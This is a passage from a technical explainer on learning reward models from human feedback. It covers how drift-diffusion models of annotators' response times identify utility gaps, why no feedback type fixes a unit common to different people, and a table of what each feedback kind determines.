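A quick choice can indicate a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates over time with random noise until it reaches a barrier at +a (choose A) or −a (choose B). The average rate of accumulation, the drift v, is the utility gap. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time,

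P(A preferred to B) = σ(2a · v), and mean decision time = (a / v) · tanh(a · v).

A more cautious person has a higher barrier, a, and makes slower, more consistent choices. The labelling temperature is 1/(2a). Choices alone determine only the product 2av, where v is the utility gap. If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the mean decision time is v/a. Multiplying 2av by v/a gives 2v², so choices and decision times together determine both v and a.

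Response times can distinguish the test prompts if the contract labels are noisy because annotators hurry. In that case, the contract prompt has a drift of 1 and a barrier of 0.25, and the near-tie prompt has a drift of 0.25 and a barrier of 1. Annotators choose the better response 62% of the time on both prompts, but take 16 times as long on the near-tie prompt.

The separation depends on fixing the variance of the noise at 1. Multiplying the drift, the barrier and the standard deviation of the noise by the same factor leaves all choices and times unchanged, so response times measure utility in units of that noise. Suppose the contract labels have a utility gap of 1, a barrier of 1 and, because the material is hard, noise with twice the usual standard deviation. A developer who assumes the usual noise would infer a utility gap of 0.5. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that researchers often model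 drift as a constant times the utility gap. That constant would also have to be the same for everyone.

Decision time excludes the time spent taking in the options. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* assumes that this extra time is known and constant for each person, and reports that not knowing it made little difference in its tests. The assumption is less plausible for chatbot responses, since long answers take longer to read than short ones. Response times also can't determine the offsets, because response times depend only on the difference in reward between the two options.

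Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. With a barrier of 1, increasing the preference from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the choices but cuts the mean decision time by about a third. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) shows that for linear reward models, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true weights. The variance of the paper's estimator, which also uses response times, grows only linearly. This estimator did better in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including an image preference task.

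### A unit common to different people

None of these methods gives different people a common unit without a further assumption. Multiplying one person's utilities, temperature, thresholds and diffusion noise by ten, and dividing their rating spread b_k by ten, leaves every comparison, tie, grade, rating, gamble and response time unchanged.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something the other leaves open. Combining these kinds of feedback doesn't help here, because they all leave each person's factor undetermined.

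The developer therefore has to assume a common unit, for example by treating everyone's tie threshold as the same amount of utility, or by giving everyone the same range between their best and worst responses. This assumption can change which response counts as better. In an earlier example, 60% of annotators preferred A by one unit of utility and 40% preferred B by six. If A and B are the only responses, A is better under equal ranges, while B is better under the original units.

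The table shows what each kind of feedback fixes for one person.

| Feedback | Offsets | Unit | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons across prompts | Fixed except for one overall constant | Not fixed | One standard applies to all prompts |
| Option with reward zero | Fixed on each prompt | Not fixed | The option is equally good on every prompt |
| Ties | Not fixed | One tie threshold | The threshold is constant |
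| Graded preferences | Not fixed | One step on the scale (margin loss) | Grades have constant, evenly spaced meanings |
| Absolute ratings | Fixed by convention | One rating point | Ratings have constant, evenly spaced meanings |
| Gambles that mix prompts | Fixed except for one overall constant | Arbitrary, but shared by all prompts | People maximize expected utility |
| Response times | Not fixed | The diffusion noise | The noise is constant and reading time is known |
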